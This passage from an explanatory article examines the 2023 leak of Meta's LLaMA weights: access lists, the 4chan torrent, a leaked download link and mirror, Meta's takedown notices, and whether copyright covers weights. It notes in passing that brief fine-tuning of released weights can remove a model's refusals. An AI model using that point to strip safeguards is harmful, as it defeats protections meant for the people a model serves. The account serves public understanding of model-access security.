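# The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights and what it shows about access lists

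## What was LLaMA, and who was allowed to have it?

LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for access, and Meta sent those it approved a link to download the models onto their own machines. It did not sell the models or offer them to the public through a website. Within about a week, somebody had posted a full copy on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which anyone could download. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also supply the file to others, so there was no central copy to delete.

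LLaMA was the first proprietary AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta had relied on an access list, the set of people or institutions that a developer has approved to receive or use a restricted model. Such a list is the obvious way to limit who has a model. How much protection it can give depends first on what the people on it receive.

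### Weights, refusals and where a model runs

A language model such as LLaMA predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement.

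The weights are also the expensive part. Training usually takes hundreds of specialised chips and tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report syndicated in the NZ Herald, and a person who has the weights, which fit on a portable hard drive, can skip nearly all of that. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's team described the models, reports that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres. It estimates that development as a whole kept that many processors busy for about five months. At two dollars per processor-hour, a going rate in early 2023, the five months come to roughly $15 million.

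All four LLaMA models were base models, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to chat, follow instructions or refuse requests. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, called LLaMA a "completion engine" in a March 2023 interview, whose transcript he published as shawwn (2023). He explained that a user who wanted an account of relativity should type "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let the model continue, rather than ask for one. ChatGPT had been trained further on human feedback. Among other things, such training teaches a model to refuse requests that its developer considers harmful.

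Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) illustrated the difference in a letter to Meta that June. They reported that when a user requested a note posing as someone's son and asking for money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The senators concluded that Meta had done little to restrict the model. That is fair up to a point, but a base model has not been trained to refuse requests, and Meta had been open about this. In the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a release, Meta warned that the models had not been trained with human feedback and could produce toxic, offensive or false text (a copy is on Hugging Face's *llama-7b-hf* page). It also told developers not to build products on the models without further work on the risks.

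Trained refusals would not have lasted long in any case. A person with the weights can train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning, and even a little fine-tuning can change its behaviour a lot. Touvron and colleagues ran a single brief experiment in which they fine-tuned the largest model on examples of instructions. It then followed instructions better, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. The same procedure can also remove a behaviour, such as refusing requests.

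Meta used distributed access, meaning that recipients on its access list downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the developer or its contractor controls, and approved users send requests over a network and get back only the output. Vice noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked this way in early 2023, keeping their newest models behind consumer websites or an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to a model.

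Whether a developer hosts a model or hands over its weights determines how much control it keeps after granting someone access. A host can log or block requests, replace the model overnight or close an account, but a developer can do none of these things once it has handed over the weights. But researchers get much more from a copy than from an API, because they can look inside the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version. Even the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law acknowledged in its letter that a full model permits kinds of testing that closed systems do not readily allow.

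### Why so many people wanted a copy

Meta named each of the four models after its rounded number of parameters, which here means the same as weights. The file sizes below are the number of weights multiplied by two bytes. The last column comes from the instructions Meta published with its code, which survive in a copy on GitHub's *LLaMA* page.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillion tokens) | Approximate file size | GPUs in Meta's example setup |
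|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 13 GB | 1 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26 GB | 2 |
| 33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 65 GB | 4 |
| 65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 130 GB | 8 |

About 82 percent of the training text came from two filtered crawls of the public web, and the rest came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code on GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

The LLaMA models stood out for how long Meta trained them relative to their size. Earlier researchers had studied how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running a model after training. A small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one of the same quality. They trained their 7B model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving at the end.

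The best-known result in the LLaMA paper, released in February 2023, was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on most benchmarks. The margins were often narrow. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gave a GPT-3 score, and it got 46.9 percent on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9. Both models were weak by present standards. LLaMA-13B solved 17.8 percent of the problems in GSM8k, a set of middle-school mathematics questions.

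At the time, though, outsiders could use GPT-3 only as OpenAI's customers. Its weights would have filled about 350 GB, more than four of the largest A100s can hold. According to Touvron and colleagues, LLaMA-13B ran on a single V100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Meta's own example code split the model across two GPUs, as the table shows, but its 26 GB of weights fit on the 32 GB version of the V100 once someone has adapted the code.

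A student or hobbyist can rent a single processor by the hour. Presser put the price of an A100 at around two dollars an hour, and said that a server with eight of them was far beyond most hobbyists. He added that even the 65B model would run on one A100. It fits in the card's 80 GB if each weight is stored in one byte, but at two bytes per weight the file takes 130 GB. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation, and it causes some loss of quality.

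People could already download other large models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX. Touvron and colleagues judged that none of them could compete with the best closed models, and their figures support this. GPT-NeoX scored 33.6 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25. ChatGPT had come out twelve weeks before LLaMA and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Many programmers wanted a similar model of their own. Presser thought that somebody would turn LLaMA into a private ChatGPT within two years, and he looked forward to having one read his email and argue with his phone company's billing department.

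### From application form to download link

In its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications worldwide from academic researchers, from people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia, and from industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form, which Meta linked from the paper and from the page with its code, giving details including an email address and earlier publications in the field.

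Meta then decided case by case. Its announcement listed the eligible groups but gave no other criteria. According to a request page preserved on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reviewers would tell applicants whether their "use case" had been approved. The page, *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*, is of uncertain origin, so it is weak evidence that Meta considered the project as well as the person.

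An approved applicant received an email with a presigned URL, which is a web address with permission built into it. Anyone who has such a link can use it without a password until it expires or its owner cancels it. The recipient pasted the address into a short script that Meta supplied, listed the model sizes wanted, and ran the script to download the files. Presser, who was outside the programme, made an informed guess that Meta generated a separate link for each person and recorded who had which.

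Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* allowed recipients of the weights to copy, distribute and modify the material only for noncommercial research. It prohibited commercial and production use, as well as any use for military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance (including research on surveillance) or biometric processing. So government researchers could apply, but a defence ministry or a police intelligence unit could not have used the models for much of its own work. Recipients also had to obey export controls and leave copyright notices in place. They could not transfer the licence without Meta's written consent, and any breach ended it automatically.

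The licence was loose about redistribution, the point that mattered most for a leak. It did not ban sharing copies outright, and it expressly allowed recipients to distribute them for their own noncommercial research if they included a copy of the licence and a line of attribution. A recipient could plausibly claim that these terms covered giving the weights to a collaborator, but not posting them on a public network, where most of the people downloading them had no part in that research. The wording left many cases between these two unclear. The licence's definition of the licensed software covers programs, algorithms and code but does not mention weights by name.

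Meta's own staff blurred the terms further. Guillaume Lample, one of the paper's authors, announced on launch day that the weights were "open and available", in a post that Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023) reproduced under a heading about researchers applying for access. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Meta was releasing the models to the research community under GPL v3, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone redistribute and sell software. The notice in Meta's download script places that script under GPL v3, but the model card lists a custom noncommercial licence for the models. A reader who saw only the posts could easily have thought the weights were free to share.

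### Why Meta restricted access at all

In its announcement, Meta explained briefly that it had chosen a noncommercial research licence and individual approval "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It spent most of the announcement arguing for wider access among researchers. Few of them, it wrote, could afford to train or run large models, which held back work on bias, toxicity and false statements, and smaller models would let more people take part. Meta had already used a request-only arrangement for an earlier model, OPT-175B.

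LeCun was blunter when someone asked why researchers had to fill out a form. The last time Meta made a model available to everyone, he replied, "people threw vitriol at our face", VentureBeat reported. That model was Galactica, a language model for scientific text that Meta released with a public demonstration in November 2022. Users posted examples of confident nonsense and offensive output, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had misjudged what people would expect of Galactica and had applied the lessons to its next models.

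Preventing misuse requires stricter control than avoiding embarrassment, because one malicious user with a copy is enough to cause harm. An application form that keeps out casual users and their screenshots will spare a company most of the embarrassment, even if thousands of researchers have the model. Meta's programme looks better suited to avoiding embarrassment. LeCun also had a commercial reason to want the models widely circulated. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said, "The platform that will win will be the open one."

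### How many recipients, and how carefully chosen?

Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA when it launched the model's successor, Llama 2, in July 2023. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) repeated Meta's number, so it is not independent confirmation. The figure covers almost five months, most of them after the leak, and may count some people more than once.

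There is no official count of how many requests Meta approved. The senators asked Meta for one in their June letter and got no public answer. The newsletter AI Snake Oil put the number of people with access in the thousands, but it seems to have counted Meta's own employees too, since it mentioned weak access controls inside the company. It is also unclear how many outsiders Meta had approved by the day of the leak, when the programme was only about a week old. That number matters for judging the list, because anybody approved later cannot have been the source. If Meta had approved only a few hundred people by then, the list failed when it was much smaller than its eventual size.

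The evidence on how Meta vetted applicants is thin and mixed. One applicant wrote in an online discussion that the weights arrived very quickly, even though the entry in the compulsory field for related publications was "None". This is one person's anecdote, and an eligible employer or a convincing project may have made up for the lack of publications. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited numerous Reddit comments that Meta had given access without much questioning. But 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* reported that industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts said Meta had turned them down for no reason they could see. Presser described the recipients as "hand-picked", though he had got his own copy through the torrent and had no inside view of the process.

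These accounts don't show what share of applicants Meta approved, because people who got in surprisingly easily and people who felt wronged are the most likely to post. If the accounts are honest, Meta neither approved everyone nor required a publication record. Quick decisions based on a coarse rule, such as whether the email address belonged to a university, would explain both kinds of account, but this is conjecture because Meta has not described its rule.

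The workload makes it plausible. Over the 144 days between the two launches, 100,000 requests average about 700 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have taken seven people working full time. In five minutes, a reviewer could look up a name and an institution, but could not find out whether the applicant shared a computer with twenty others or believed on principle that all models should be free.

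Even a slow and careful review would have controlled only who received the files from Meta's servers. Meta had no technical means of tracking a file after that, and few legal ones. Its licence did not require recipients to encrypt the weights, limit them to named colleagues, report a loss or delete their copies when the licence ended, and it gave Meta no right to inspect anything. A professor could in good faith put the models on a departmental server, and every student with an account there would have had access to them without appearing on any list of Meta's.

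Someone later uploaded the 7B model to Hugging Face as *llama-7b*, with a note asking visitors to use it only if Meta had approved them and they had lost their copy or had trouble converting it. At one count, the page showed 193,615 downloads in a month. Such counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people was certainly lower. The page relied on visitors' honesty about whether they had filled in Meta's form.

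## How did the weights reach the public in a week?

On 2 or 3 March 2023, six or seven days after Meta's announcement, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of LLaMA weights. By the early hours of 5 March, copies were also on Hugging Face and on a fast commercial storage service, from which anyone could download all four models with a single command. There is no public evidence that anybody broke into Meta's systems. The files seem to have leaked through the application programme, and volunteers outside the programme did much of the spreading.

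The times below are in US Central Time, which Shawn Presser used in his notes.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Meta announces LLaMA and invites applications |
| 2 or 3 March | "llamanon" posts a torrent on 4chan, and someone proposes adding the link to Meta's own GitHub page |
| 4 March | A GitHub user offers Meta links to copies on Hugging Face |
| 4 March, 10:34 p.m. | Presser announces a way to download the files directly from Meta's server |
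| 5 March, 2:43 a.m. | Presser notes that Meta has closed this route |
| 5 March, 3:58 a.m. | Presser's own copy is online and his script points to it |

### The first post

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most detailed account of the 4chan post. It says the post appeared at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, 2 March, in a long-running thread on the site's technology board where users tried out chatbots for role-play. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give the date as Friday, 3 March. Time zones don't explain the difference, because 9:45 on Thursday evening in India is Thursday morning in the United States. The American outlets may have dated the leak from when the link began to spread beyond 4chan. The Thursday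 date is a little more likely to be right because the account that gives it includes the hour, but only one outlet reports it.

The sources also differ on what the torrent contained. According to Analytics India Magazine, llamanon released only the smallest and largest models, 7B and 65B. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, refers to "the entire package", but it cites The Verge, which mentioned only a torrent "of the system". All four models were certainly in circulation by the night of 4 March. The set Presser downloaded came to 235,164,838,073 bytes, and the four models at two bytes per weight should take up about 234.8 billion. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were circulating, so llamanon may have released two models before a fuller torrent appeared.

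Somebody soon posted the link on Meta's own page on GitHub, the site where the company had published its code. They did it through a pull request, a proposed change that any user can submit and the project's owners can accept or reject. It proposed listing the torrent alongside Meta's application form, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". Other people can read a pull request before the owners decide on it, so those who visited the project to apply for the models could find a link to an unauthorised copy there. Analytics India Magazine took the proposal as a dig at the application process. The programmer Simon Willison called it "a totally cyberpunk move" in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023).

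A second pull request on 4 March offered Meta copies on Hugging Face, again supposedly to save bandwidth. (Analytics India Magazine described a second request as a link to another torrent, with an alternate set of weights.) The Hugging Face copies were easier to use than a torrent, since visitors could download them like any other model on the site. They were also easier to remove, because Hugging Face controlled the servers and could delete the files when Meta sent takedown notices.

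80 Level credited Amjad Masad, chief executive of the programming company Replit, with noticing the torrent first. It also treated the person who opened the pull request as the leaker, which no other account supports. Anyone who had seen the link on 4chan could have opened the request. The project description that 80 Level attributed to this "alleged leaker" was Meta's own description of its code.

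People were running the models almost immediately. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced a 4 March post by a user who had finished downloading the torrent and loaded the 7B model in about 22 GB of graphics memory. Vice covered the leak on 7 March, and Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) followed a day later, when the weights had been public for most of a week.

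### Why nobody could call the torrent back

To share a file over BitTorrent, a user runs a program that divides it into pieces and calculates a hash for each one. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and changing even one byte of the data gives a different hash. The program collects the hashes in a small description of the torrent, which has a hash of its own. To let other people find the torrent, the user needs to post only a magnet link, a line of text that contains this last hash but none of the model.

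When someone opens the link, their program looks for other people sharing the same torrent. It can get a list of them from a server called a tracker, or search a directory that the users' own computers maintain between them. It then downloads different pieces from different people, checks each against its hash and discards any that don't match. It can share each piece as soon as that piece passes the check, before it has the whole file. Seeders are users who have every piece and keep sharing. A popular torrent tends to get faster because each new downloader also supplies pieces to others.

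The torrent therefore depended on llamanon's computer only until it had uploaded every piece once. After that, other people held all the pieces between them and could keep sharing them if llamanon switched the computer off. Sending 235 GB takes about 26 hours on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, though a university connection could do it far faster. During those first hours, disconnecting that one machine might have left the torrent incomplete, but Meta would have had to notice the post, find the machine and persuade an internet provider or a university to act.

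Deleting the 4chan post would have achieved little, since readers could copy the link anywhere, and some had already put it on GitHub. If a tracker shuts down, users can still find each other through a shared directory. A torrent does stop working when the last complete copy goes offline. In the comments on Slashdot's repost of Vice's article, one reader complained that the LLaMA torrent had no seeders (users sharing a complete copy), and another replied, "There are now". Even then, anyone who has finished downloading the files can start a new torrent if the old one stops working.

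### The download link in the torrent

Presser started by downloading the torrent, like everyone else. In the interview he published as shawwn, he recalled that the download was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. He found Meta's download script, which the torrent's creator had included with the weights. The script still contained somebody's personal link.

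The link still worked, so Presser downloaded the models from Meta's server at up to 220 megabytes per second and was experimenting with them within about half an hour. Meta evidently had not limited the link to one download or one computer, since he was using someone else's link on his own machine. Such limits are common for sensitive files and would have blocked Presser's download, but not the torrent.

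Presser announced the discovery on Twitter and, under the username shawwn, published a script in the GitHub repository *llama-dl*. Users could download all four models by pasting one line into a terminal. He acknowledged on the page that knowingly using a private link meant for someone else might be illegal. He doubted that Meta would pursue anyone, because going after people for using what it had advertised as open would risk its reputation among researchers. He also thought that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professionals. He wrote that he would object to people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, but that AI was "not there yet".

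Presser argued that his opinion of the leak hardly mattered, since determined people could get the models from the torrent anyway. That was true, but his script also brought in less determined people, who no longer needed to find a working torrent, install a program for it and wait most of a day.

Within hours, someone told him the link was down. He concluded that Meta had shut it off, which he had expected. Such links can also expire on their own, but the timing suggests that someone at Meta had seen his announcement.

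Presser responded by setting up a mirror, a complete copy of the files on another server. Hosting popular files of this size is normally expensive, because storage companies charge for each gigabyte that users download. At nine cents per gigabyte, a common list price at the time, delivering the full set once would have cost about $21, and delivering it to a thousand people about $21,000. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had launched a storage service called R2 that did not charge for downloads. When the link went down at around two in the morning, Presser copied everything to R2 and changed his script to download from there.

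Presser remembered this taking 90 minutes. The two notes on his GitHub page are 75 minutes apart, but he had already started copying when he wrote the first. His announcement then went viral and had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview on 6 March. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models as a result, though he gave no count.

### Copying times and Meta's reaction

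How much a quick response could have achieved depends on how long the files took to copy. At 200 MB/s, the set's 235,164,838,073 bytes take 1,176 seconds, or just under 20 minutes.

| Source of the files | Speed | All four models | 7B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's server, through the leaked link | 200 MB/s | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Presser's mirror | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes | 6 minutes |
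| Torrent on 4 March | 11 MB/s | 6 hours | 20 minutes |

Presser timed two of these downloads. Getting everything from Meta took him 19 minutes and 21 seconds. Getting it from the mirror, using a server in Chicago, took 98 minutes and 13 seconds, according to a later version of shawwn's page. He estimated the six hours for the torrent from its speed that day. The torrent had evidently sped up since he faced a wait of more than 16 hours, at about 4 MB/s.

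A machine in a data centre can make better use of these speeds than one at home. A household with a 100-megabit connection can receive at most 12.5 MB/s, so downloading the full set from any of the three sources would have taken more than five hours. People with rented servers gained most from the leaked link, and they were also best able to run the largest model and pass on copies.

Presser said that Meta closed the link within two hours of his telling everyone about it, but the timestamps suggest it took longer. The tweet linked from his GitHub page was posted at 10:34 p.m. on 4 March, according to the time encoded in its ID number, and he recorded the closure at 2:43 a.m., just over four hours later. He may have been counting from when the GitHub page went up, if that was after the tweet, and he may not have recorded the closure immediately. The evidence fits a gap of two to four hours.

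Two hours would be a quick response for a company on a Saturday night, but one machine downloading at 200 MB/s could have fetched all four models in about 20 minutes, and many machines could download at once. To stop the first person who saw the announcement from getting the whole set, Meta would have had to cancel the link within those 20 minutes, and within about one minute to keep them from getting the 7B model. After Meta did cancel the link, Presser replaced it in less time than Meta had taken to respond.

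Meta could also have cancelled the link earlier. If the link was in the torrent that llamanon first posted, and Analytics India Magazine has the right hour, it had been public for more than 60 hours before it stopped working. An employee who opened the torrent could have found the script, as Presser did, and cancelled the link before Presser publicised it. Meta would then not have been supplying the files to strangers from its own server, but the torrent would still have been available, and anyone who finished downloading it could have copied the files to R2. Cancelling the link earlier would probably have delayed the fast mirror by some hours or a day.

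### Who leaked it?

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official version that Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Other researchers who had downloaded the leak also told The Verge that it was legitimate.

Presser's download provides a separate check on the torrent. After fetching the files through Meta's link, he opened the torrent in a BitTorrent program and pointed it at the folder where he had saved them. The program began sharing straight away, without downloading anything first, which it could do only if his files matched the hashes in the torrent. The torrent therefore contained the same files that Meta's server was sending out. This is good evidence that nobody had tampered with the weights in the torrent Presser used, but it does not cover every copy that later appeared online.

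Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the leak was authentic or where it came from. It told several outlets that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It did not specify whether "some" meant the leaker, the thousands who downloaded the files without applying, or both. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak. In one takedown notice, Meta came closer to admitting it by calling a copy of the model an unauthorised distribution of its property.

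Most observers inferred that an approved recipient had leaked the weights. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, thought this most likely because Meta had given the model only to selected people. The torrent contained stronger evidence, a link of the kind that Meta sent to successful applicants. Presser cited Meta's application programme when he rejected a rumour that a Meta employee was responsible. Analytics India Magazine wrote that Meta had put an identifying code in the leaked model specifically to catch leakers, but this looks like a garbled account of the ordinary download link.

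However, the link shows only whose permission was used to download the files, not who posted them. The recipient may have posted them deliberately. But since the torrent contained Meta's script as well as the weights, it may have been a copy of somebody's download folder, which a colleague or student could have taken from a shared server. A recipient could also have forwarded the link to a friend, an intruder could have found it in a stolen email account, or someone could have applied under a false name. Any of these would have left the same link in the torrent.

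How we judge Meta's access list depends on how the weights got out. More careful vetting might have caught an applicant using a false identity, and perhaps one who openly believed all models should be public. It would have done much less against a careless recipient with trustworthy credentials, and almost nothing against a thief.

Presser expected Meta's records to show whose link it was, but the company has not publicly named anyone. The name llamanon does not identify the poster, because 4chan users can post without registering and type any name they like. Someone trying to hide would normally have removed the link from the torrent, so the poster may have been careless, unconcerned about being caught, or using somebody else's link.

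The motive is unknown too. The link was posted among people who wanted chatbots for role-play, which suggests that the leaker wanted to share the model for fun at least as much as to promote open research, but the choice of forum is weak evidence of motive. Some people suspected Meta itself. A Slashdot reader asked whether the leak was a publicity stunt, pointing out that the pull request with the torrent link had been on the company's page for days. In *[Discussion] LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a commenter wrote that the leak was "by design", because a model distributed in this way was bound to get out. This implies that Meta should have foreseen a leak, but no evidence has emerged that it arranged one.

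## What did Meta and Congress do, and did any of it work?

Meta kept running the programme through which the weights had apparently leaked. In March 2023 it sent takedown notices to websites, and in June two US senators demanded an explanation. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

### Keeping the programme open

On 6 March, a few days after the torrent appeared, Meta said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers (Nellis, 2023, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, Reuters). Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models, and gave no sign of planning a stricter procedure.

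Chris Meserole, who directed AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought this left LLaMA "in the worst place of all". The model was still fairly closed to the general public, he told CyberScoop, but any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

Closing the programme would not have changed that. It would have cut off the researchers who followed the rules, while everyone else carried on using the torrent. The programme also still gave researchers Meta's permission to use the weights, which the torrent could not. A university or company with a legal department would hesitate to build a project on files from 4chan, so Meta's approval kept some value for them, though it no longer mattered to anyone willing to ignore the rules.

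Meta was sending takedown requests by 7 March. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a staff message telling a user that Meta had requested the removal of "this published model". The wording and Delangue's job suggest that the page was on Hugging Face, although Vice attributed the message to GitHub. Delangue also warned users not to upload LLaMA weights.

### How a takedown notice works

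These requests relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. A website that stores files for its users risks being liable when those files infringe somebody's copyright, and GitHub notes that a single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000. The DMCA shields the website from that risk if it removes material after receiving a valid notice. The procedure on GitHub goes as follows:

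1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends a notice that identifies the work and the place where the infringing material appears. The sender must swear to be acting with the owner's authority.
2. GitHub publishes the notice and passes it to the user. If the complaint concerns only some of the files in a repository (a project's folder on the site), the user gets about one business day to change them. If it concerns the whole repository, GitHub disables it without waiting.
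3. The user can reply with a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. GitHub forwards the counter-notice to the owner and waits 10 to 14 days, which the DMCA counts as business days. If the owner sues the user in that time, the material stays offline. Otherwise GitHub restores it.

GitHub checks that each document has the required parts, but it does not judge who is right. A notice based on a weak copyright claim can therefore still get material removed if the user does not reply.

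Disputing a takedown notice also carries risks. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires the user to give a name, a physical address and a telephone number, and to consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. GitHub removes personal details from the version it publishes but may give the full document to the complainant. Someone who had uploaded leaked weights under a pseudonym would have had to give Meta their name and an address where it could serve a lawsuit.

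But a counter-notice also puts pressure on the owner, who has to go to court and defend its copyright claim to keep the material offline. For Meta, that would have meant asking a judge to rule on whether anyone can own copyright in model weights.

### The notice against Presser's repository

In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, the repository with Shawn Presser's download script. The script had been pointing to his mirror for 15 days. OpSec Online, a firm acting for Meta, sent the notice and accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's property. The wording looks like a template for pirated films, since language models aren't streamed.

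Many GitHub users had forked the repository, which means they had made copies in their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks alone unless the complainant lists them. But when a network of forks has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the complainant declares, based on a representative sample, that most infringe. OpSec included this declaration in the exact words GitHub asks for. The next day GitHub disabled the entire network of 403 repositories, including Presser's.

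The takedown covered many repositories but probably removed no weights. Presser's repository contained a short script that downloaded the weights from Cloudflare's R2 storage service, which the notice does not mention. GitHub would not have accepted the weights as ordinary files, because it limits those to 100 MB and the smallest LLaMA model takes 13 GB. Anyone who had saved the script or the address in it could have kept downloading the weights while the mirror stayed up.

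Copyright owners can sometimes act against people who help others infringe, so Meta had some reason to target the script. But that argument works only if downloading the weights infringes copyright. Meta had little basis for objecting to the script's code. If Presser had reused parts of Meta's download script, that script's GPL v3 licence allowed it.

GitHub has a separate procedure for complaints about leaked sensitive data and does not accept copyright notices for them. A complainant can also allege that a project bypasses a technical barrier protecting a copyrighted work. GitHub reviews such claims with legal and technical experts and leaves the project online if it can't decide, so Meta's ordinary copyright notice was the quicker option.

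Presser posted a draft counter-notice dated 31 March. Above it was an instruction to write a reply arguing that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable, so a chatbot had evidently written the draft. It still had blanks for a name, address and telephone number. GitHub requires users to complete every field, so the draft would not have been valid as it stood.

Presser seems to have filed a proper counter-notice later. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a Business Insider report, the affected user sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub then restored the repository, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. This second-hand account matches GitHub's procedure, under which the repository would come back only if Meta did not sue. If Presser filed on the date of his draft, the waiting period ended between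 14 and 20 April, and the repository was offline for 24 to 30 days.

Meta's decision not to sue is weak evidence about the strength of its claim. Winning would have removed a script that hundreds of people had already copied, but suing risked a ruling that weights have no copyright protection, which would have hurt Meta far more than the script did. Suing an individual could also have hurt Meta's standing among researchers, as Presser had predicted.

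### Does copyright protect weights?

In the United States, copyright protects original works by human authors, not effort or expense. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings because collecting names and numbers took work but no creativity. By the same reasoning, the roughly $15 million of computing time spent on LLaMA does not give Meta a copyright.

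The main argument against copyright protection is that no person wrote the weights. Meta's engineers wrote the training program and chose the text, but the program set each of the 65 billion numbers in the largest model by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The applicant in that case had listed a machine as the only author of a picture, so the ruling does not settle whether copyright applies when people design a process and a machine carries it out.

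Another argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional, and copyright does not cover a process, system or method of operation. People use weights by loading them into a program that multiplies them by other numbers to produce text, not by reading or enjoying them.

Presser's draft included a version of this argument, along with some weaker ones. It claimed that most of the training data was in the public domain because it was publicly available, but most web pages are under copyright even though anyone can read them. An author can also hold the copyright in a new work made from public-domain material.

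The draft also relied on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression if there are very few ways to express the idea behind it. The doctrine fits weights poorly because many sets of weights can do the same job. If Meta had retrained LLaMA from a different random starting point, it would have got different weights and a model of about the same quality. But much of the difference between those sets would come from chance rather than the human creativity that copyright requires.

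The best argument for copyright in the weights rests on the choices people make before training. Meta's team decided which sources to include, how to filter them and how often to use each one in training. Copyright can protect a creative selection or arrangement of material even when it does not protect the individual items, so Meta might own a copyright in its training collection. It would still have to show that this creative selection survives in the weights, where the collection is no longer visible.

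Supporters of copyright protection can also point to ordinary software. Copyright covers the machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from a programmer's source code, although no person wrote those instructions line by line. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled program is a translation of what the programmer wrote, while a language model's weights mostly reflect patterns in text by other people.

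Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta, claiming among other things that LLaMA was a "derivative work" of their books, as Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* explains. A derivative work is an adaptation, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and needs the original author's permission. The judge rejected this claim in November 2023. The ruling removed a rival claim to the weights, but the judge did not have to decide whether Meta held any copyright in them.

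Plagiarism Today noted that many commentators found Meta's takedown ironic, since Meta had trained the model on other people's copyrighted work without permission. The two positions are legally compatible, because a court could find both that the training was lawful and that the model deserved protection. It could also find that the training was lawful but anyone was free to copy the model, which would have made the GitHub notice groundless.

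The question still appears open in 2026. The arguments against protection look stronger for a base model like LLaMA, because human choices affected its weights only indirectly. A developer might have a somewhat better claim to a chat model trained on conversations its staff wrote, but it would face the same objection that a machine set the numbers.

Trade-secret law would not have helped Meta much either. It protects valuable information only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers under a licence that let them share copies for noncommercial research.

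### Who was bound by the licence?

Meta's licence raised a separate legal question, because a licence can also work as a contract. Copyright applies to everyone, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 (2023) defines the licensee as the person entering into the agreement, or the employer or organisation that person is acting for.

An American appeals court explained the difference in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on a disc with a licence that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the disc and resold the listings over the internet. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings, but it enforced the licence against Zeidenberg because he had accepted its terms. It added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street, although copyright would still limit what the finder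 could do with the software on it.

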